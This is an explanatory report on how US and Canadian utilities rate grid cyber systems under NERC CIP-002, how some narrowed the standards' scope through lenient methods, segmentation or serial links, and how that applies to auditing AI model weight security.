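# How utilities reduce what grid cybersecurity rules cover under NERC CIP-002, and what this means for audits of AI model weight security

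## How utilities rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact

Electric utilities in the United States and much of Canada follow a common set of cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. One of these, CIP-002, requires each utility to rate the computer systems that run its part of the grid as high, medium or low impact, based on how much harm their loss or misuse could do. Systems rated high or medium must meet many more requirements in the other CIP standards than systems rated low. Utilities assign the ratings themselves, and auditors check them afterwards.

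A utility that finds the requirements burdensome can meet them or change something so that fewer apply. Some of these changes make the grid harder to attack, but others alter only the paperwork. Auditors will face the same difficulty when they check how an AI company guards its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Somebody has to decide which systems protect the weights before auditors can judge those systems, and the company will usually know more about that than the auditors do.

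### Who writes the rules and who checks them

The duty to comply comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, a US statute. That section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards for the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. In 2006 FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC drafts the standards, and FERC reviews and approves them. Companies on NERC's register must comply with every approved standard that applies to them. The register listed about 1,673 US entities in June 2025, according to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026).

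NERC delegates much of the monitoring and enforcement to six regional bodies, including ReliabilityFirst and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. FERC can also enforce the standards on its own. Its staff have led CIP audits every year since fiscal 2016, and they publish what they learn without naming the utilities. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) gives the fullest account for this report's purposes.

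FERC approved the first eight mandatory CIP standards in January 2008. At that time, utilities identified their own critical assets using methods they chose. The fixed criteria described below came later.

The standards apply to the Bulk Electric System (BES), which is broadly the transmission lines of 100 kilovolts (kV) and above and the larger generators connected to them. It excludes the local lines that bring power to houses. In Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the consultant Patrick Miller explains that conventional generation is included if a single unit is above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) or a whole plant is above 75.

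### Finding the systems that count

Consider an invented utility. It owns a gas-fired plant with four units of 425 megawatts (MW) each, 1,700 MW in all. It also owns wind farms that together reach 1,600 MW, a control center from which its staff run the wind farms, and several dozen substations. The version of the standard now in force is CIP-002-5.1a, and under its Requirement R1 the utility begins with places, not computers. It must go through six types of asset:

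- control centers and backup control centers
- transmission stations and substations
- generation
- facilities critical to restarting the grid after a blackout, including generators that can start without outside power
- schemes that automatically trip or adjust equipment to keep the grid stable
- for companies that distribute power to customers, certain protection systems, such as those that automatically cut off 300 MW or more of demand to save the rest of the grid

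The utility then identifies the BES Cyber Systems at each of these places, using a chain of definitions in NERC's glossary. Any programmable electronic device is a Cyber Asset, so an old electromechanical relay, which has no processor, doesn't count. A Cyber Asset is also a BES Cyber Asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that reliable grid operation depends on. The utility groups one or more BES Cyber Assets into a BES Cyber System.

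The 15-minute test resolves most disputes about what belongs in scope. Folkerth gives examples of systems that pass and fail it in *The Lighthouse*, a ReliabilityFirst column on the CIP standards. A digital protective relay passes because it acts on the grid within milliseconds. The controller of a boiler feed pump at a power station also passes, because its failure affects the plant within seconds. A computer that unloads coal from a train does not pass, because the plant can burn the coal it already has. A meter that records a generator's output for billing also fails, provided nobody uses its readings for real-time decisions.

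The clock starts when the device acts wrongly or fails to act when the grid needs it. Any months an intruder may have spent inside the device before then don't count, so a slow attack does not take a relay out of scope.

Utilities may not count redundancy when they apply the test. If they could, a utility with a dozen operator consoles in its control room could argue that no single console could harm the grid, because the others would take over if it broke. It could argue every console out of scope this way, along with every server that has a twin. Redundancy protects well against breakdowns but does little against an attacker, who wants to send commands from the console rather than switch it off. As Folkerth points out, one compromised console is enough. Twin machines also tend to run the same software, with the same flaws.

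The rules still cover some devices that fail the 15-minute test because of the systems they protect or share a network with. Firewalls, remote-access servers and the computers that control door access fall under many of the same requirements as the systems they guard. A device on the same protected network as a BES Cyber System takes the rating of the highest-rated system on that network, even if the device itself has no effect on the grid. This is because an intruder can use the device to reach the other systems.

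The utility decides how to group its devices into systems. It may treat each device as a separate system, everything at a site as one system, or choose a grouping in between.

### Applying Attachment 1

After identifying its systems, the utility rates them using the bright-line criteria in Attachment 1 of the standard. Only control centers can rate high. Every control center of a reliability coordinator, the body that watches over a whole region of the grid, rates high. The control center of a balancing authority, which matches generation to demand from moment to moment, rates high if it does this for 3,000 MW or more in one interconnection. (An interconnection is one of the few very large networks, such as the Eastern or the Western, within which all generators run in step.) Control centers of transmission and generator operators rate high when their staff run certain assets that are important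 enough for a medium rating.

Most of the criteria for medium impact turn on size. For the invented utility they work out as follows.

| Asset | What the criterion measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant, 1,700 MW at one site | Generating capability at a single plant, with the line at 1,500 MW (criterion 2.1) | Medium, but only for systems that can affect 1,500 MW or more |
| Control center for wind farms totaling 1,600 MW | Combined capability of the generation run from it, with the line at 1,500 MW (criterion 2.11) | Medium |
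| Substation at 500 kV | Voltage alone (criterion 2.4) | Medium |
| Substation with two 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line, each to a different substation | Points per line: 1,300 + 1,300 + 700 = 3,300, with the line at 3,000 (criterion 2.5) | Medium |
| Substation with four 230 kV lines | Points per line: 4 × 700 = 2,800 (criterion 2.5) | Low |
| Substation at 138 kV | No points below 200 kV | Low |
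| One wind farm of 150 MW | Far below 1,500 MW | Low |

At the gas plant, Criterion 2.1 covers only shared systems that could, within 15 minutes, disrupt units totaling at least 1,500 MW. Each of the four units produces 425 MW, so a controller that reaches three of them (1,275 MW) rates low, while one that reaches all four rates medium. Identical devices in the same building can therefore have different ratings, depending on how many units each can reach, and a utility can bring the whole plant down to low by separating the units' control systems.

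The control center's rating depends on what its staff operate. Criterion 2.11 adds up all the generation they run, and FERC staff read it to include small generators that are not part of the BES. If the utility also ran its gas plant from this control center, the rating would rise from medium to high, because a generator operator's control center is rated high when it runs a plant that meets criterion 2.1. The gas plant's own control room does not count as a control center if its staff run only that plant, because the glossary definition requires a generator operator to run generation at two or more locations.

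Both capability criteria use the highest figure from the preceding 12 calendar months, so a utility that retires a unit in March cannot lower its rating in April.

Several of the remaining medium criteria leave the decision to an organization outside the utility. A regional planner can designate a generating plant as necessary to avoid serious trouble on the wider grid, and a reliability coordinator can identify a plant or substation as critical to the limits within which the grid operates safely. Either decision makes the systems there medium impact, whatever the size of the plant or substation. A utility has less influence over these criteria than over a count of its own megawatts.

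Everything else in the six types of asset rates low, including most substations and power plants. Generators that would restart the grid after a blackout also rate low, unless they meet a criterion for a higher rating. "Low" refers only to the impact on the stability of the grid as a whole. Folkerth thinks the London substation whose transformer fire left Heathrow Airport without power for 18 hours would probably have rated low under the CIP standards.

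Attachment 1 bases the ratings on potential consequences. It has no criterion for how well the utility defends a system, how old its software is, or whether anyone can reach it from the internet. Outside connections matter only afterwards, when the utility works out which requirements apply at that rating.

The utility must review its identifications at least once every 15 calendar months, and the senior manager in charge of its CIP compliance, or that manager's delegate, must approve them. Both requirements apply even if the utility has identified nothing.

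### What turns on the rating

Nine CIP standards (CIP-004 through CIP-011, and CIP-013) apply to medium-impact systems but not to low-impact ones. They cover staff, network perimeters, physical security, system security, incidents, recovery, configuration changes, protection of information and suppliers. Nearly everything a utility must do for a low-impact system is in one attachment to CIP-003. The table compares the requirements for medium-impact and low-impact systems as of December 2026.

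| Subject | Medium-impact system | Low-impact system |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Identify each system | Identify the sites that contain one |
| Staff | Background checks and training before access, if the system has External Routable Connectivity | Reminders about security practice every 15 months |
| Network access | A defined electronic perimeter, with controlled entry points | Only necessary inbound and outbound connections |
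| Software patches | Check for new security patches at least every 35 days | No requirement |
| Configuration | Keep a record of the approved setup and authorize changes to it | No requirement |
| Vulnerability assessment | At least every 15 months | No requirement |
| Incident response plan | Test at least every 15 months | Test at least every 36 months |
| Recovery plan | Required | No requirement |

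External Routable Connectivity means that someone outside the system's electronic perimeter can reach it over a routable protocol such as Internet Protocol (IP). A medium-impact system without this connectivity keeps its rating but is exempt from several requirements, including background checks. A utility can therefore reduce the requirements that apply to a system by lowering its rating or by removing its External Routable Connectivity.

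The columns differ partly in how often requirements must be met, but more in the rows where low-impact systems have no requirement. A utility does not have to know what software a low-impact relay runs, or whether that software has changed since last year. A prudent utility will keep track anyway, but an auditor cannot require it to.

FERC staff call identification and categorization "the foundation of the Reliability Standards", because a utility with the wrong rating may never put the right controls in place. A utility that rates a system too low can pass an audit of every requirement it believes it has and still lack the protections the system needs.

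Under Requirement R1, utilities must list the sites that contain a low-impact system, but they are expressly not required to list the systems themselves. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the record whether a substation holds three low-impact systems or thirty, or whether one has dropped out since the last review. This gap is smaller in practice. Folkerth explains that a utility may choose to protect everything at a low-impact site, in which case nobody needs a list of systems. If it chooses to protect only the BES Cyber Systems there, it will need a list to know what it is protecting, and its auditors will need one to confirm that those systems are protected.

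NERC grades violations of Requirement R1 by counting the assets that a utility never considered, the high- or medium-impact systems that it failed to identify, and the systems that it left unrated or rated too low. It does not count ratings that are too high. Under NERC's *Cyber Security — BES Cyber System Categorization*, the approved next version of the standard, a utility with 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems commits a violation of the lowest severity if it rates up to five systems too low, and a severe violation if it rates more than 15 too low. Since utilities group their own devices into systems, the same misjudgment at one plant could count as anywhere from one error to twenty, depending on the grouping.

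### Which version applies, and until when

FERC approved CIP-002-5.1a in December 2016, and it remains in force. NERC's board adopted a sixth version in May 2020, but it never took effect. On March 19, 2026, FERC approved two further versions. CIP-002-7 is one of eleven standards that NERC revised to allow for virtualization, in which software lets one physical machine do the work of several. CIP-002-8 builds on it with a new definition of a control center and a new points test for transmission companies' control centers, but keeps the three ratings and the 1,500 MW thresholds. FERC ordered that CIP-002-7 be retired immediately before CIP-002-8 takes effect, so most utilities will go straight from 5.1a to 8.

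The change takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) and *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) from IESO, the Ontario grid operator. Utilities may adopt the new standards earlier. The law-firm blog Troutman Energy Report gives the date as April 1, 2028, but the formula it describes is the first calendar quarter to begin at least 24 months after May 26, 2026, which starts on July 1, 2028.

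The requirements for low-impact systems have a separate timetable. The version in the table above, CIP-003-9, took effect on April 1, 2026, as ReliabilityFirst announced in its March letter. A stricter version, CIP-003-11, takes effect on July 1, 2029, and will also require utilities to detect intrusions and provide password protections for remote users.

### Scope reduction and scope gaming

Scope reduction here means any change that results in a rule covering fewer systems or applying less strict requirements to them, whatever the motive or the effect on risk. Scope gaming is scope reduction that a utility makes to escape requirements and that does not lower the harm an attacker could do.

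The invented utility's control center, which at 1,600 MW is 100 MW over the threshold, can illustrate both. Suppose the utility sells 200 MW of its wind farms to another company, which runs them from its own building on its own computers. Once the 12 months have passed, the control center rates low, and an intruder there can shut down 1,400 MW instead of 1,600. Suppose instead that the utility keeps the wind farms, moves the controls for 200 MW to a desk in the next room with the same staff and servers, and declares two control centers of 1,400 MW and 200 MW. The figures on the form match those after the sale, but an intruder who takes over the servers can still shut down all 1,600 MW.

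Three questions distinguish such cases: what quantity the rule measures, what the utility changed, and whether the change reduced an attacker's reach. In both versions of the example, the rule measures megawatts per control center. The sale reduced an attacker's reach because it changed who can control the wind farms. The new desk left that reach the same because it changed only what the utility calls a control center.

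"Reach" here means the equipment that an attacker could disrupt from one point of entry. It is narrower than risk, which also depends on how easily an attacker can get in. After the sale, the control center has a lower rating and so fewer required controls. For example, the utility no longer has to check for security patches. If it relaxed its defenses to the new minimum, an intruder could disrupt an eighth fewer megawatts but might get in more easily, so the overall risk could rise. A smaller reach is good evidence that a change was more than paperwork, but it does not prove that the grid became safer.

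Motive is even harder to establish. A utility that rates a control center too low because it misread a definition leaves the same security gap as one that does so on purpose, and an auditor cannot tell the two apart from the rating alone. The three questions don't depend on motive, since an auditor can answer them all from drawings, network diagrams and the equipment itself. If the answers show that the rating fell but the system's reach did not, the utility has a security problem whatever it intended. The auditor needs further evidence about why the utility made the change before calling it gaming.

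## The first rule, under which utilities named their own critical assets

Versions 1 to 3 of CIP-002 let each utility decide which of its assets were important enough to protect. A utility could therefore reduce its obligations to almost nothing without changing a plant, a power line or a computer. Many utilities reported that they had nothing to protect, and NERC eventually replaced their judgment with its own bright-line criteria.

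### How a utility drew up its lists

All three versions first required the utility to write a "risk-based assessment methodology", with procedures and criteria for judging which of its assets were critical (NERC, *Standard CIP-002-2*, 2009). The utility had to consider control centers, substations, generation and a few other types of asset, much as it does today, plus anything else it thought appropriate. But it could consider a substation and then leave it out, and the standard set no size or voltage at which an asset had to be included.

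Once a year the utility applied its method and listed its Critical Assets. NERC's glossary defined these as facilities, systems and equipment whose loss or degradation would affect the reliability or operability of the grid. The utility then used this list to identify its Critical Cyber Assets, which were computers that were essential to running a Critical Asset and either used a routable protocol in certain ways or accepted dial-up connections.

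The protections in the other CIP standards applied to the computers on the second list. Both lists could be empty, as long as a senior manager or delegate approved them every year in a signed and dated record. A utility with empty lists had almost no further duties until the next annual review.

Version 1 also gave utilities a reason not to add to their lists. Once a utility's compliance date had passed, it had to meet every requirement for a newly listed asset from the day of listing, so each addition could put the utility in violation. NERC acknowledged this disincentive in a December 2009 bulletin, *Newly Identified Critical Assets and Critical Cyber Assets*. It deferred possible violations for assets that utilities added before April 1, 2010, when version 2 would give them time to comply. The deferral covered only assets that a utility named voluntarily, not those that NERC or a regional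 body identified in an audit, so a utility with doubts about its list had reason to correct it before an audit.

### The survey of 2008

By then NERC knew how utilities were using their discretion. It had asked them to certify their own compliance with CIP-002 for the period from July 1 to December 31, 2008. Michael Assante (2009), NERC's chief security officer, reported the results in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry dated April 7. Among entities not affiliated with one another, 31 percent reported at least one critical asset and 23 percent at least one critical cyber asset. About a quarter of the entities that listed a critical asset therefore found no computer there that qualified as a critical cyber asset.

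Assante thought the overall figures were partly good news, because most of the smaller companies on NERC's register own nothing that deserves the highest priority for protection, and the standard was supposed to make utilities set priorities. The figures for particular kinds of company worried him more. Only 29 percent of generation owners and operators had identified a critical asset, and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners had. Seventy-three percent of the companies in two groups that the standards' implementation plan set apart had listed nothing. Assante said NERC would examine whether so many companies really owned no asset whose loss would affect the grid.

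The survey counted companies, not equipment, so a company with one small power station weighed as much in the percentages as a company with twenty large ones. The percentages therefore don't show whether the lists covered nearly all the equipment that mattered or left out some of the largest plants in the country.

Assante attributed the missing assets to engineers asking, of each substation in turn, whether the grid could survive its loss. Planners design the grid to survive the most severe single failure, a principle known as N-1, and in some cases several failures, so the answer will usually be yes and few substations will seem critical. Assante accepted this reasoning for equipment breakdowns and, to a lesser extent, for physical attacks. But it fails against a network intruder, who can manipulate every device in a substation at once, or the devices in several substations. The intruder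 can also misuse the equipment, which may do more damage than switching it off.

FERC had made a similar point in Order 706, which approved version 1 in January 2008. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), also known as Order 761, restates that N-1 is not an appropriate way to identify critical assets, because a cyberattack can strike several at once.

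Joe Weiss, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, criticized utilities more harshly two days after Assante's letter. In Control Global's *The electric utility industry needs to address all of their critical assets* (2009), he wrote that utilities had used CIP-002 to minimize their lists and that far too many cared only about compliance. He also alleged that some had removed network connections, or generators' ability to restart the grid after a blackout, to avoid the standards. He gave no names or numbers. It is impossible to tell from the lists alone whether a utility left a plant out by habit, as Assante thought, or on purpose.

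### "Add in" and "rule out"

Assante suspected that some utilities had used an "add in" approach, in which they assumed that no asset was critical and then added those for which someone made a case. He suggested that utilities might do better with a "rule out" approach, in which they treat every asset as critical until they have shown otherwise.

In principle, a utility that analyzes everything it owns will reach the same list whether it adds assets in or rules them out. The two approaches differ when some assets haven't been analyzed. Suppose nobody at the invented utility has studied what an intruder could do from one of its 138 kV substations. That substation stays off the list if the utility adds assets in, but if the utility rules assets out, the substation stays on the list until an engineer explains why the grid could cope with its misuse.

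Ruling assets out also gives auditors a written reason for every exclusion, which they can challenge, whereas a utility that adds assets in only has to explain the ones it has already agreed to protect. But ruling out requires much more analysis, most of it on equipment that will turn out not to matter, and a utility that wants a short list can still write weak reasons for its exclusions.

Assante could only recommend the change, because the standard let utilities choose their own methods. He asked them to re-examine their methods and lists, and said that NERC and the regional bodies would review the many companies in those two groups that had reported no critical assets. Compliance audits were due to begin on July 1, 2009.

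### Counting what the utilities had left out

In Order 706, FERC had told NERC to give utilities guidance on their methods for identifying critical assets and to develop a process for outsiders to review and approve their lists. NERC wrote the guidance and spent two years reviewing the methods used by utilities of various sizes. In its petition for approval of version 4, NERC (2011) told FERC that these methods generally did not identify all critical assets. It proposed to replace them with 17 bright-line criteria that every utility would apply.

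While drafting the criteria, NERC required utilities to report how many assets they had identified under their existing methods and how many would meet a set of draft tests. Some of the results follow.

| Type of asset in the draft test | Identified under utilities' own methods | Meeting the draft test |
|---|---|---|
| Generating plants larger than the local contingency reserve, or than 2,000 MW | 59 | 229 |
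| Transmission facilities at 500 kV or higher | 270 | 436 |
| Transmission facilities with four or more lines at 300 kV or higher (Eastern and Western interconnections) | 140 | 224 |
| Transmission facilities with four or more lines at 200 kV or higher (Texas and Quebec interconnections) | 48 | 115 |
| Transmission facilities essential to a nuclear plant's requirements | 46 | 123 |
| Automatic schemes that affect the grid beyond the local area | 105 | 158 |

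These figures count equipment, so they help answer the question the 2008 survey left open. Utilities had identified about a quarter of the large plants and about three-fifths of the 500 kV facilities as critical. Small companies with nothing to protect cannot explain why the rest were left out, because every asset in the right-hand column was large or important by some engineering measure. The figures therefore support Assante's more worrying reading.

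These figures don't prove that each omission was an error. Respondents told NERC that some of the questions were confusing, including the one about generating plants. Some utilities also disputed the tests. NV Energy told FERC that size alone should not decide whether an asset is critical, and that a 500 kV threshold would cover some of its lines that were not essential to the wider grid. Hydro-Québec objected that the criteria were based on megawatts and volts rather than an asset's importance to reliability, and wanted utilities' own methods to continue alongside them. If these utilities were right, part of the gap reflects a crude test, but it would take many such cases to explain why utilities had left out 170 large plants.

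### Where 1,500 MW came from

The draft test for power plants counted any plant larger than its area's contingency reserve, and also gave 2,000 MW as a fixed alternative. The contingency reserve is spare capacity that a balancing authority, alone or with its neighbors, keeps ready in case a generator or line fails. NERC's standards require at least enough of it to cover the most severe single failure. Losing a plant larger than the reserve is dangerous because operators may not be able to replace its output quickly.

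Respondents complained that the reserve was not a specific amount and changed daily. The drafting team then asked the regional bodies how large their reserves were in practice. It chose a single figure of 1,500 MW, which NERC described as derived from the most significant reserves in all regions. Using federal data, the team estimated that about 146 generators in the United States would meet the new criterion, and that they made up 29 percent of the country's installed capacity. "Generators" must mean whole plants, since the criterion adds up the units at one site.

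Findings From the Field (2011), a blog for practitioners, arrived at a similar number from NERC's statistics for 2009. It found that 163 of nearly 5,700 generating sites had a nameplate capacity of 1,500 MW or more. The rule would thus reach less than 3 percent of sites, although many of the others were tiny, and the statistics included generators as small as 0.1 MW.

The final criterion probably covered fewer plants than the draft test (an estimated 146, compared with 229), even though the fixed figure fell from 2,000 to 1,500 MW. The comparison is rough because the estimate of 146 covers only the United States. The draft test covered more plants because it also counted those that were large only by local standards. For example, in an area with a reserve of 900 MW, a 1,200 MW plant would have met the draft test but falls below the final threshold. Anyone could check the final threshold,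 but it fit local conditions less closely.

NV Energy argued that the threshold had no technical justification. FERC disagreed, citing NERC's account of the reserves and giving weight to NERC's technical expertise. That account explains where the number came from but does not show that a 1,400 MW plant needs less protection from an intruder.

Basing the threshold on contingency reserves also brought back the assumption that Assante had criticized, because utilities size those reserves for a single failure. An attacker who disabled two 1,000 MW plants at once would remove more power than the reserve could replace, yet neither plant would meet the criterion. Version 4 partly addressed this by adding up all the generation run from one control center, but it did not cover two plants with separate owners and the same vulnerable software.

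### What the bright lines fixed

FERC approved version 4 in April 2012. Its criteria classified an asset the same way whoever owned it, and an auditor could check the classification against a meter reading or a diagram. A utility could no longer shorten its list by writing a lenient method. The criteria also brought in more assets, including every generator that a transmission operator's plan relied on to restart the grid. FERC said the number of control centers identified as critical would rise from 425 to 553.

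Those 553 were 74 percent of all control centers, which left nearly 200 outside the rule. FERC had written in Order 706 that it could hardly imagine a control center of a reliability coordinator or transmission operator that was not critical. One of NERC's regional bodies, the Southwest Power Pool Regional Entity, warned that an attacker could use a small control center to reach a larger one, because control centers routinely exchange data. FERC agreed that NERC should consider these connections. NERC and the utility PG&E said the next version would rate every control center medium or high. But under the version now in force, a control center that runs less than 1,500 MW of generation can rate low.

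Under the old rule, NERC or a regional body could identify a missing critical asset during an audit. FERC asked whether they should be able to do the same under version 4. Trade associations and several utilities objected that such discretion would make the criteria less clear. FERC concluded that it, NERC and the regional bodies could not add assets that the criteria left out. For example, a regional auditor convinced that a 1,400 MW plant below the threshold needed protection could not use CIP-002 to make its owner protect it. Utilities could still protect such assets voluntarily, and NERC could issue alerts recommending that they do so.

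Version 4 never took effect. NERC soon submitted version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013 in Order 791, *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013). Utilities kept naming their own critical assets under version 3 until version 5 replaced it, years after Assante's letter.

Version 5 introduced the high, medium and low ratings. Every BES Cyber System now rates at least low, which brings the rule closer to Assante's "rule out" approach, because a utility cannot drop a system altogether by declaring it unimportant. At first the change meant little in practice, because version 5 required no specific controls for low-impact systems, a gap that FERC noted and ordered NERC to fix. The medium and high ratings still work by ruling systems in, since a system stays low unless it meets one of the criteria.

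The bright lines also let every utility work out exactly how to stay below them. Two plants of 1,490 and 1,510 MW present almost the same danger, but only the larger one can contain medium-impact systems. Version 4 already counted only those computers at a plant that could affect 1,500 MW or more. The owner of the hypothetical 1,700 MW gas plant could have avoided most of the requirements under the old rule by writing a method that left the plant off its list. To avoid them under the new rule, the owner has to separate the units' control systems.

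## Changing network connections to leave the rule's reach

Under versions 1 to 3, a utility could keep its list short through its network connections as well as through a lenient method. It could name a substation as critical and still not be required to protect any computers there, if none of them had a routable link to the outside or dial-up access. This may help explain why some companies in the 2008 survey reported critical assets but no critical cyber assets. Version 5 brought unconnected computers into scope, but made many requirements depend on a similar test, External Routable Connectivity.

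### Routable and serial links in a substation

Suppose the invented utility's 500 kV substation has twenty digital relays, which open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. Staff in the control center monitor the substation through software called an energy management system. A routable link, which uses Internet Protocol (IP), connects that system to a remote terminal unit (RTU) in the substation. Every message on the link carries a network address, so routers can forward it between networks. Unless something blocks the traffic, an intruder on the utility's office network, or in another country, can send messages to the RTU.

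The RTU exchanges data with the relays over serial cables, often using an older protocol such as Modbus. A serial cable joins devices directly, and the messages sent over it have no address that a router could use. An intruder elsewhere can reach a relay only if a device in the substation passes on the intruder's messages. That device might be the RTU or a protocol converter, a small box with a serial port on one side and a network port on the other.

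### How version 5 changed the test

Under versions 1 to 3 of the CIP standards, even a serial relay could count as a Critical Cyber Asset if it communicated with the outside through a routable link. Tom Alrich's blog post *Roll Your Own, Part V* (2014) cites a 2010 NERC guideline for this.

Version 5 removed connectivity from the first step. The 15-minute test applies to a relay whether it has a routable connection, a serial one or none, so all twenty relays in the example rate medium. Connectivity matters only at the next step, when the utility works out which medium-impact requirements apply. The glossary defines External Routable Connectivity as the "ability to access" a system from outside over a two-way routable connection.

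Version 5 covered more serial devices than version 3 but did less to control the lines leading to them. Version 3 required utilities to declare an access point wherever data crossed the electronic perimeter, including on serial lines. In *NERC CIP ESP Gaps Non Routable Holes in the Security Perimeter*, Steve Parker (2013) called version 5 a step backwards because it dropped this requirement for serial links. The perimeter in version 5 has to enclose only devices on a routable network, so utilities may leave serial relays outside it.

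### Reports that utilities avoided routable links

The reports come mostly from consultants. In 2009, Joe Weiss alleged that some utilities had removed network connections to avoid the standards. He had already criticized the exemption for non-routable protocols in *Key issues for Implementing a Prudent Control System Cyber Security Program*, soon after FERC approved version 1. He wrote that such exclusions and the loose rules for naming critical assets had let utilities minimize their lists, in some cases to zero, and that many utilities also left the excluded systems out of their own vulnerability assessments. If so, these utilities were also failing to find out how exposed those systems were.

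Parker made a similar claim in Power Magazine's *Introduction to NERC CIP Version 5*, writing that owners had kept a wide range of assets out of the earlier versions "simply by avoiding the use of routable communication protocols". As a result, he said, many generating plants had almost no obligations under the standards. Parker was in a good position to know, since he had worked for the utility PacifiCorp and helped set up the CIP audit program at the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC). But he gave no numbers and named no plants, and "avoiding" could mean several things. An owner may have disconnected a working network link, canceled an upgrade, or had serial controls since before the standards existed. In the last case, the owner changed nothing and so did not reduce its scope in the sense used here.

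Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton studied more systematically how the CIP standards affected the grid's cybersecurity risks, but the published summaries of their work include little about connections. CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a summary of Clark-Ginsberg's talk on the study, reports that the standards reduced many risks and "at times may have worsened them". It doesn't specify which risks grew worse or mention routable links. CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, a page about the project, reports that the researchers promised participants confidentiality and kept their questions very general. Those precautions were sensible, but they make it hard to connect a finding to any particular plant or change.

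*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the incentive to cut connections. It reports interviews with 22 people who had implemented, audited or drafted the standards, or advised utilities on them. Fourteen described a zero-tolerance regime, in which a single missed patch can be a violation. One said that 99.9 percent effectiveness still counts as non-compliance. Under version 3, a utility could escape all such requirements at a substation by cutting the substation's outside connections. The incentive is weaker now, because utilities must check the patches on a medium-impact system even if it has no routable link.

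There is no public count of the connections that utilities removed or chose not to install. Parker's account plausibly describes the way many plants stayed outside the early rules, since the rules plainly allowed it. The stronger claim, that utilities disconnected equipment to escape the rules, rests mainly on Weiss's word.

### The dispute over protocol converters

Transmission companies had to apply Version 5 from 2016, which raised the question of whether relays have External Routable Connectivity when the link from the control center is routable as far as the RTU and serial from there to the relays.

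One of Alrich's customers argued that its relays did not, because its RTUs only polled them, asking for readings at intervals and sending the results to the control center. According to the customer, someone who broke into an RTU could not reach a relay. Alrich found this persuasive but warned that a utility should be ready to prove it to an auditor.

Alrich's *Follow-Up to Last Week's Serial Post (not Post Cereal)* (2014) supported the warning within days. In it, a security professional at a large utility described a model of RTU that, if badly configured, let a remote user log in to any relay behind it and reprogram the relay as if plugged directly into its serial port. This is one anonymous report about an unnamed product, but it shows why a network diagram cannot settle whether an outsider can reach the relays, since the answer can differ between two substations with identical wiring.

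In January 2015 Morgan King, an auditor at WECC, distinguished devices that only convert messages between routable and serial form from devices that end the routable session and start their own serial session. King thought that, of the two, only the first gave the relays behind it External Routable Connectivity. To King, a device that made users log in before connecting them to a relay was clearly the second kind.

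In April, NERC issued a memorandum that seemed to take a stricter view. Many transmission companies and at least one regional body read it to mean that a routable link anywhere between the control center and the relay was enough to count as External Routable Connectivity (ERC). Alrich (2015) argued in the post *ERC* that the two positions were compatible, because NERC had considered only simple converters. The table compares the strict reading with the one King and Alrich preferred.

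| What the device in the substation does | Can an outsider reach the relay through it? | External Routable Connectivity, strict reading | External Routable Connectivity, King and Alrich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts each message and passes it on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires a login, then opens its own serial session | Yes, with a valid login | Yes | No |
| Only polls the relay and forwards the readings | Not if it works as intended | Yes | No |

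Under both readings, a device that only converts messages to another form where they enter the substation does not end the connection if the same session continues behind it. A utility that claimed otherwise would have fewer requirements to meet, but an intruder could still reach the same equipment.

The strict reading is easy to audit, but it treats a relay that nobody outside can command the same as one that anybody on the network can reprogram, so a utility would get no credit for installing the safer device. Under King's reading it would, and that reading fits the polling RTU well. It is less convincing for the login. A login makes the relay harder to reach, but someone who steals a password can still pass through the gateway and change the relay's settings. The glossary refers to the ability to access a system, and a user who has logged in has that ability.

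King's reading also required auditors to recognize a "protocol break", which nobody had defined. Alrich asked how anyone would know that a session had been broken. Another auditor soon told him that a login was not enough, and that the device also had to rewrite the user's commands and act as a go-between. In a later post, Alrich said that NERC needed to rewrite its definition of connectivity. He suggested a list of worked cases, some with connectivity and some without, because he expected any dictionary-style definition to fail.

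### NERC's reference models for low-impact sites

NERC was meanwhile drafting access controls for low-impact sites, and its guidance included diagrams of typical connections, called reference models. In Reference Model 6 of CIP-003-6, a low-impact system had a serial link to a second device, which had a routable link to the outside. NERC's drafters took essentially the same position as King, concluding that the system had no external routable connectivity if the second device broke the session at the application level, or checked the user's identity and then opened a new connection.

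The definition for low-impact systems covered only "direct" access, and in July 2015 FERC questioned how NERC was interpreting that word. Alrich (2015) observed that Model 6 at first looked much like Model 4, which showed an ordinary IP-to-serial converter. FERC approved the standard in Order 822 in January 2016 and told NERC to clarify what "direct" meant.

NERC's drafters responded by dropping the defined term and writing the test into the requirement. In Reference Model 5 of the next version, CIP-003-7, a device again converts a routable link to a serial one, but the guidance now treats the low-impact system behind it as connected. The site complies because the same device also controls access. A utility with such a gateway could now admit the connection and show how it controlled it, instead of having to argue that its equipment was unconnected. That control is more useful for an auditor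 to check.

FERC's order did not extend this solution to medium-impact systems. Alrich found that ironic because he believed the dispute over medium-impact relays had prompted FERC's concern.

### Whether the converter itself is in scope

A converter can expose a relay without being subject to the CIP standards, because they exempt communications equipment between separate electronic perimeters. The Idaho National Laboratory brief *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025) traces the exemption to the early 2000s, when utilities leased lines from telephone companies that FERC had no authority over.

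Someone later proposed that NERC revise CIP-002 to treat protocol converters as BES Cyber Assets. A commenter pointed out that a single link may change form several times (NERC, 2023). For example, data may cross an IP network before entering a substation on a serial line. An auditor who checks only the cable entering the substation would miss the IP segment.

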